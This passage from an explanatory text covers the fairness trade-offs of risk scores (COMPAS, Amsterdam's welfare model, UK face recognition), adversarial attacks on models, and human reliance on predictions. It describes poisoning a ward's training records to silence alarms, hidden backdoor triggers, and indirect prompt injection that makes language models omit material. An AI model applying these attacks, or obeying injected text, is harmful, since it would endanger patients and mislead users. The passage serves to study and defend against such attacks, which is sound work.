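- *Equal predictive value:* a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.
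- *Calibration within groups:* the scores are well calibrated in each group taken separately.

The choice of fairness measure depends partly on whose perspective the analyst takes. An honest welfare claimant wants to know how likely the model is to flag honest people like her. An investigator wants flags to be equally likely to be correct for every group of claimants. Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration because the hospital was using the score to measure need.

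### Why the definitions conflict

When base rates differ, a realistic model cannot satisfy all three definitions. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. It contains pN positives, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who are really negative gives

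FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table applies the identity to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
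|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| False flags | 233 | 140 |
| Negatives | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Developers could reduce the first group's false-positive rate to 20% without changing its PPV, but only if the model missed 70% of that group's positives instead of 30%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. If a model is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of the people who turn out positive, and y the average score of those who turn out negative. Then

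p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in two groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is a perfect model, which gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. The analysis treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's published counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

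| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both measurements were correct, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure should be equal for the two groups.

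Most of the gap ProPublica found follows from the difference in base rates. If both groups had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 38%, roughly midway between their actual values, the formula would still give false-positive rates of 42% and 26%. A court could equalise these rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

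The formula takes the base rates as given, but they may be inaccurate. Court and jail records show arrests and charges, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. Northpointe's defence would then rest on agreement with a distorted record, which is also the weakness of the hospital algorithm's good calibration for cost.

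### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draw on code, documents and test results that the city disclosed. To protect applicants' privacy, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. It could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures exactly.

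The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age. Because other characteristics can act as proxies for these, they also compared the model's errors across groups. They decided that every group should have the same *false-positive share*, the percentage of all applicants in the group whom the model wrongly flags. An investigator may demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

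Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. As with COMPAS, the base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. However, city staff labeled the applications, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

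To reduce the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards the false-positive shares of the two groups were almost the same. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

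Lighthouse Reports overstates the proofs when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. The proofs also do not explain why parents fared worse, since the developers had not tried to correct any bias that affected them.

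In internal tests before the live pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city also claimed in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed from the first version, which wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

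The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Like rebalanced training data, such a sample inflates the scores, and Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold would have solved this part of the problem. The reversal is harder to explain, but chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications are few for comparing groups. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15.0% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the relative difference would have been 22%. A gap at least that large would appear in about one such pilot in thirteen even if the model's real error rates were equal for men and women.

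Staff wanted perhaps another year to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager said the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

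### Official tests of face recognition

Error rates can differ between groups by far more than they did in Amsterdam. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to compare a suspect's picture with images in the Police National Database. The test's *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches that return a match although the person is not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports these rates:

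| People in the search images | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The software would return a false match in about 4 of every 10,000 searches for white people who are not in the database, and in about 990 of every 10,000 such searches for Black women. The rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men, so a single figure for Black people understates the rate for Black women. A false match does not by itself lead to a wrongful arrest, but police inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting on them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

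These gaps depend on how the police set the software. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that they appeared at a lower accuracy setting. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said in response to the test that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

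Software with "no statistically significant bias" can still have different error rates for different groups. In March 2026 the laboratory published a test of different software, made by Corsight, which Essex Police had used to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and the laboratory found the differences between groups not statistically significant. A gap of that size would fall just short of the usual standard for significance with 100 men in each group, but would easily meet it with 200. A separate Cambridge University study did find that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy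 risks* reports.

In the Cambridge study, the software was more accurate for Black people, but the researchers still saw a possible problem. If a Black person and a person of another race are both on a watchlist and walk past the camera, the police are more likely to stop the Black person. Equal error rates require equal false-negative rates as well as equal false-positive rates. Here a lower false-negative rate burdens the group that has it, whereas in the hospital it would benefit that group.

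### Whether to automate the decision at all

A city could satisfy a fairness definition and still do harm. If Amsterdam's model had wrongly flagged half the applicants in every group, its false-positive shares would have been equal. Fairness metrics measure how a burden is distributed across groups, but they do not show whether a government should impose it.

This was the main objection of the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised Amsterdam. In March 2022 it urged the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, questioned whether officials may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled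 to welfare but have not applied.

De Zwart also doubted that the tests could find every bias. A model might treat women and migrants fairly as groups but treat migrant women unfairly, or only those in certain neighbourhoods. Even five characteristics with two values each produce 32 subgroups, so the pilot's 1,600 applications would average only 50 per subgroup. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can really only establish discrimination after it has occurred. She wants governments to address the deeper causes of discrimination, but finds it difficult to say whether they should stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

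Human decisions can be biased too. After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that stopping the pilot meant choosing the caseworkers' process, which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

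This reply is a good argument for testing caseworkers as rigorously as models, but a weaker one for Smart Check, which did no better than the caseworkers in the pilot. It also doesn't address the Participation Council's objections. One member said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory, and the council's complaint about proportionality would also apply to human screening if caseworkers opened as many needless investigations.

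Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* predicts that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as face recognition improves. Opponents will then have to argue about whether the police should scan faces in the street at all, and greater accuracy will not settle that question.

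## Adversarially corrupted predictions

Deliberate corruption needs its own class because tests on ordinary cases show only how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for a case that the model gets wrong, so a low failure rate in those tests offers little protection.

On ordinary data, the relevant figure is the generalization error, P(h(x) ≠ y). Under attack, it is

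P(some change d of size ε or less makes h(x + d) ≠ y)

The limit ε restricts the attacker to changes that don't alter the correct answer. For example, a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign. Researchers call an input altered in this way an *adversarial example*. It differs from a forgery, such as an intruder replacing a sick patient's pulse and blood pressure with healthy values, which would keep the ward alarm silent but also deceive a doctor reading the same chart.

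### Small changes that all push the same way

Suppose a model scores an image of 1,000 pixels by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows their signs can brighten the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and darken the others by 0.1. Each change raises the score by 0.001, but together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If each pixel instead gets brighter or darker by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

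The difference matters for every image whose score is near the threshold. If scores are spread evenly between −5 and 5 and the threshold is 0, random changes of this size alter the model's answer for about one image in 400, while the attacker can alter it for one in five. The ratio between the two movements in the score is the square root of the number of pixels, so for an image of a million pixels it would be 1,000 instead of about 32. A test with random noise is therefore a very poor guide to the effect of attacks, especially for large images.

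Image classifiers in real use are nonlinear, but they can behave almost linearly when the input changes slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one attack that replaces the network with a linear approximation. It also mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that don't match what people perceive. The two explanations are compatible, since many tiny weights could add up to a feature that no person would notice.

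### Why a second model may not help

Engineers often guard against random breakdowns by adding a backup. If two detectors each miss one sign in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign only once in a million. But the misses may not be independent under attack, because one attack can fool both detectors.

An attacker who cannot see the weights of the model above can train a substitute on similar pictures. If the two models' weights have the same sign for 750 of the 1,000 pixels, changes designed for the substitute push the real model's score in the intended direction at 750 pixels and in the opposite direction at 250. The score still moves by 0.5, about 16 times as far as random changes typically move it. A backup model trained on the same pictures may be just as vulnerable.

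Researchers call this effect *transfer*. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned partly the same boundaries between classes, and one in which a single pattern, added to most images, misled networks of different designs. Models that combine images with text have not proved more robust merely because they use two kinds of input, and researchers have attacked both at once.

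### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. It distinguishes three goals. An attack on *integrity* makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, such as no alarm for a particular patient. An attack on *availability* keeps others from using the system, for example by making an alarm so inaccurate that the hospital turns it off. An attack on *privacy* extracts information without changing the predictions, so it falls outside this class.

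In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. Few real attackers do, but developers assume it to find out how bad an attack could be. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

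Access determines which attacks are possible. The table covers the four that matter most here.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker must control | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | In use | The input, or an object in front of the camera | Those for the altered inputs |
| Poisoned training data | In training | Some of the training records | All of them, or those for chosen cases |
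| Hidden trigger | In training and in use | The training data or the model, and later an input | Those for inputs that contain the trigger |
| Hidden instructions | In use | A document or web page that the model reads | Answers that draw on that material |

An intruder who can edit a ward's live records has access to the model's inputs. A supplier who delivers the finished model may have access to everything in the table except the patients' records, and would still need someone to add the trigger to the model's input. The table can therefore help a hospital decide whom to vet and which systems to lock.

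### Road signs in the laboratory and on commercial cars

In a 2018 experiment, black and white stickers on road signs caused an image classifier to misread the signs from various distances and angles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Results like these suggested that an attacker with only a printer could keep a car from recognizing a stop sign.

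In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested that more broadly, on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the camera. They designed each attack on two publicly available recognition models, as substitutes for the carmakers' own, which are secret. One car reads stop signs, two read speed limits and one reads both, which gives 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons.

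Every car recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. An attack that had worked against one commercial car in its original paper failed against all four cars.

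An attack that works half the time would fail in all three runs in one case out of eight, so no single failure in the table of results proves much. But if all 28 attacks worked half the time, it would be practically impossible for every one of them to fail in all three runs. The low speed may also have affected the results, since a faster car has less time to detect a sign.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, it hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 50% chance at each moment, it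 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make a car see a sign that is not there. If a fake sign had a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten independent moments, the car would remember it 65% of the time. The moments are not really independent, since successive camera pictures resemble each other, but the direction of both effects is clear. Memory cannot explain all the results, because the car that forgot stop signs resisted every attack and the car that both attacks fooled remembered them.

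Even the successful attacks only kept a stop sign off the car's display. Whether the car then fails to stop depends on the driver and on other software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made one component miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on the driving system as a whole. It also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

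Newer designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, have fewer separate stages that could catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) used a printable pattern to attack several research planners of this kind on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In the drive examined most closely, the pattern mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the simulated car off the road or into the wrong lane. These are benchmark results for research software, and the tests on commercial cars are a reason not to assume that they apply to vehicles on sale.

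### Medical images

Hospitals are also exposed to altered inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which added noise changed a model's reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal. Such an attack could lead to unnecessary treatment, and the reverse change could conceal a disease.

An X-ray goes from the scanner to the model inside the hospital's network, so an attacker generally needs access to that network or to the machine. Protection therefore comes mostly from access control, and the X-ray experiment shows only what could happen once that has failed. An attacker with access can alter the file exactly, pixel by pixel, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and in different light.

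### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can change a model's training data can affect future patients. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned the data for a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. When malicious samples made up 8% of the data, the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot.

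Damage that widespread would probably show up in an ordinary accuracy test, but a targeted attack is harder to detect. Suppose a ward trains its alarm on 100,000 patient-days, of which 200 show a rare pattern of readings, and 80 of those 200 ended in deterioration. An intruder marks 72 of the 80 as uneventful. The recorded risk for the pattern falls from 40% to 4%, below the ward's 5% threshold, so the new alarm does not sound for such patients. The intruder has changed 0.07% of the records, and the model's predictions change for only 0.2% of patient-days, so its overall accuracy barely changes. If the test records come from the same altered archive, the test will count the missed alarms as correct.

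In *clean-label* poisoning, attackers shift what a model learns without altering the labels, by submitting examples that someone else then labels correctly. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof that defences against attacks on whole subgroups have basic limits.

### Triggers hidden in a supplied model

A *backdoor*, or hidden trigger, is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a mark to some training examples and gives them all the same false answer, so the model learns to connect the mark with that answer. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

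A hospital or police force that buys such a model cannot find the trigger by testing accuracy, because its test cases do not contain it. Specialists can look for unusual patterns inside the network or try to reconstruct the trigger, but these methods mostly assume a fixed mark in an image. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Other researchers have designed backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody has yet shown that they are practical. Buyers therefore have to rely heavily on knowing who trained the model and on what data.

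### Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may follow a sentence phrased as an instruction in a letter, web page or guideline. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. The user has done nothing unusual and is often the one harmed. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which such text made models summarise sources wrongly or hide some of them. In a hospital, a summary that left out an allergy could be just as dangerous as a false one, and a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission.

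Many medical systems look up documents before they answer, so an attacker can hide instructions in those documents. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical language models, tests these instructions as well as ones typed by a user. It also criticises the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, for counting an answer in the wrong format the same as a dangerous recommendation. Hallucination rates have a similar flaw. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies defences for medical systems made up of several models, where an injected instruction can spread because one model's output becomes another's input.

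### Attacks outside the laboratory

Outside research, people have attacked deployed models, including one that controlled access to public benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company ID.me, which verified identities for several American states' unemployment agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed photos or videos of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

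Decisions about benefits are safety-critical in the wide sense used here, but the direct loss in these cases was money. The other real-world attacks that Vassilev and colleagues document in the NIST taxonomy involved phishing pages, spam filters, a malware-scanning service and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016. Tay, the spam filters and the malware service all kept learning from what the public sent them. None of the documented attacks targeted a hospital's predictions or a car in traffic. The taxonomy mentions vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes and misread stop signs, but only as examples of what altered images can do.

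Such attacks could have gone unrecognised, since only traces of tampering would reveal them, but motive probably also helps explain why so few are known. The fraudsters could make money by fooling a face check, whereas someone who wants to cause a crash or harm a patient has simpler methods, such as removing a road sign. Real attackers also seem to prefer simple techniques. Among 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the most effective change. A defence tested only against calculated changes could therefore miss a simple disguise such as a wig.

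### What defences achieve and what they cost

*Adversarial training* adds altered inputs, with their correct answers, to the training data. The linear model shows why this helps and why it costs accuracy. The most an attacker can move its score is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀|) = 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

A model that used only ten pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, would limit the movement to 0.1, but it would ignore the evidence in the other 990 pixels and so make more mistakes on ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues report the same trade-off for real networks, and note that generating new attacks throughout training requires extra computation. They add that a model optimised for robustness can treat groups less fairly, so a hospital that reduces one class of failure may increase another.

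*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. With two possible answers, if a share p of all noisy copies would give the winning one, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, the limit is 2.33σ. The method measures a change by the square root of the sum of its squares, so altering 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each is a change of 3.16. A guarantee against it needs noise of about 1.36 per pixel, nearly 14 times the alteration itself. Noise that strong can hide the details the model needs, and some inputs will get no guarantee at all.

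*Formal verification* proves that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the prediction. It has worked on small networks, but it has not been practical for the largest ones because it requires too much computation and works only on certain types of network.

Many other defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke 13 published defences. These failures are a reason for caution about *AD²* (2026), which detects interference with a self-driving system's cameras. It performed well in a driving simulator, but only against attackers who did not know it was there. Its developers argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid ordinary interference.

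When attacks are rare, a detector can also raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it catches. A car that switched to a backup controller at every alarm might become less safe.

Hospitals and carmakers can also limit what an attacker can reach or what a fooled model can do. They can restrict who edits training records, keep proof of where data came from and cap the number of queries to the model. Vassilev and colleagues find that no current method fully protects language models from injected instructions, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will get through. For example, a hospital could have one model read outside documents and give only a different model permission to change prescriptions.

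### Whether people notice

Researchers often describe altered images as imperceptible, but they usually limit the size of the change rather than check whether people such as radiologists or drivers can see it. Tests with people are scarce. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt seriously with human factors, two of which concerned human perception. They used keywords and automatic comparison of abstracts before a manual check, so they may have missed some papers, but hardly enough to change that conclusion.

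The limited evidence does not support relying on people as a safeguard. Fan and colleagues cite studies of images crafted to deceive both models and people in a hurry. They also argue that fooling the model is not enough for an attack to succeed, because the operator may still reject the output. An attacker may target the operator's trust in the system instead of a single prediction.

Many physical attacks are not hidden. A driver who sees stickers on a stop sign will probably take them for vandalism and stop anyway. But a nurse who sees only a risk score cannot see that the input was altered.

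## How a failed prediction passes the operator or is stopped

A failed prediction causes harm through what people or machines do, or fail to do, in response. When a person makes the decision, they can stop a wrong prediction, but they can also follow it by mistake or reject a right one. A nurse who acts on every alarm never rejects a correct one but also follows every false one. Dismissing every alarm would stop all the false ones but also reject all the correct ones.

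### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust and reliance can differ. In an example from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a bank customer may distrust an adviser but follow the advice because nothing better is available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular suggestion. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) names time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence as other influences on reliance, and concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

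*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so the answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital that surveys its nurses' trust in an alarm would still have to observe how they respond to it.

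Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Trust should therefore match what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In one of their examples of overtrust, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In an example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

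An older set of terms describes people's behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, define *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and *misuse* as relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the opposite error, *disuse*, as under-use. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering how well people can do what remains. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, if a hospital sets a very low alarm threshold and expects one busy nurse to sort through the alarms, she will probably stop checking them.

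The scheme's three operator responses draw on both sources. The terms "overtrust" and "distrust" come from Lee and See, but here they describe behaviour. Overtrust corresponds to misuse, and distrust and ignoring are both forms of disuse.

### When an operator improves on the model

Take a decision with two options, such as whether a welfare claim needs an investigation. If the model's prediction is wrong, rejecting it gives the right answer, and if the prediction is right, rejecting it gives the wrong one. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of right predictions that the operator accepts, and c the share of wrong predictions that the operator rejects. The final decision is correct when the operator accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one, so

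team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the operator accepts 95% of its right predictions. The result depends on how many of the 100 wrong predictions the operator rejects:

| | c = 30% | c = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 30 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 885 (88.5%) | 915 (91.5%) |

The first operator corrects 30 errors but creates 45 new ones by rejecting right predictions, so the agency would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone. In general, the operator improves accuracy only if

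(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − r)

Dividing both sides by (1 − a) × (1 − r) shows that the operator must reject wrong predictions more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones. That is more than nine times as often for a 90% accurate model, and more than 99 times as often for a 99% accurate model.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and show that an operator who rejects right and wrong predictions at the same rate can never beat a model that does better than chance. They also show that an operator who rejects more than 20% of the predictions of a 90% accurate model must do worse than the model, since fewer than half of those rejections can be correct. They warn against judging a change in the system by accuracy alone. If a new display led the first operator in the table to accept everything, team accuracy would rise from 88.5% to 90%, although the operator would no longer stop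 any errors.

Team accuracy, like a model's accuracy, counts a miss and a false alarm equally. If a nurse dismisses a random 60% of the ward's 1,140 alarms, she removes 588 false alarms and adds 96 misses. The share of correct decisions rises from about 90% to 95%. But if a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, as before, total harm rises from 1,740 units to 2,976. A hospital that knows these weights should multiply each side of the condition by the harm that the operator prevents or causes.

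### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of decisions that agree with the model, but people can agree with a model without relying on it. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. If the doctor never looks at the model's output, the two will still agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

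The quantities r and c also cannot show whether the operator used the model. A doctor who has not considered a single prediction may still make the same decision as the model in 80% of the cases where the model is right, and a different one in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. Both r and c are then 80%, and the formula still gives the correct team accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues solve this by asking people to decide twice, before and after they see the prediction. They leave out the cases in which the first decision already matched the prediction and calculate two shares:

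- *Relative AI reliance:* of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the prediction was right, the share in which the person switched to it.
- *Relative self-reliance:* of the cases in which the person was right at first and the prediction was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

The doctor who never looks at the screen has a relative AI reliance of 0% and a relative self-reliance of 100%. The *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses, is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. It would also detect this doctor, but it does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

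Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which half of its predictions were wrong. For one group, the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction.

| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
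| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the prediction | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the prediction | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people without highlighting switched to the model's answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. This suggests that they mostly kept their first answer whatever the model predicted, so the figures do not support well the paper's conclusion that these people could recognise wrong predictions to a high degree. With highlighting, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which is some sign that people could tell right predictions from wrong ones, although the increase in relative AI reliance was only just significant. Neither group did significantly better with the model than without it.

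Schoeffer and colleagues note that the two-step method may lead people to anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions do not include a separate judgement before the prediction appears. Researchers also differ on what to call it when a person who was wrong at first switches to a correct prediction. Some call this "beneficial over-reliance", according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), while others call it appropriate or correct reliance.

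*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements between operator and model in which the operator follows the model. The appropriate level is the share in which an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the model, choosing whichever source is more likely to be correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether each prediction turned out to be right, because the operator has to decide before anyone knows that, and it is sometimes reasonable to follow a prediction that proves wrong.

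Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about 1,000 scans, and one of them is right each time. The model is right on 90% of the 600 sharp scans and 30% of the 400 blurred ones.

| Whose answer counts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always the radiologist's | 340 |
| Always the model's | 660 |
| The model's on sharp scans, the radiologist's on blurred ones | 820 |
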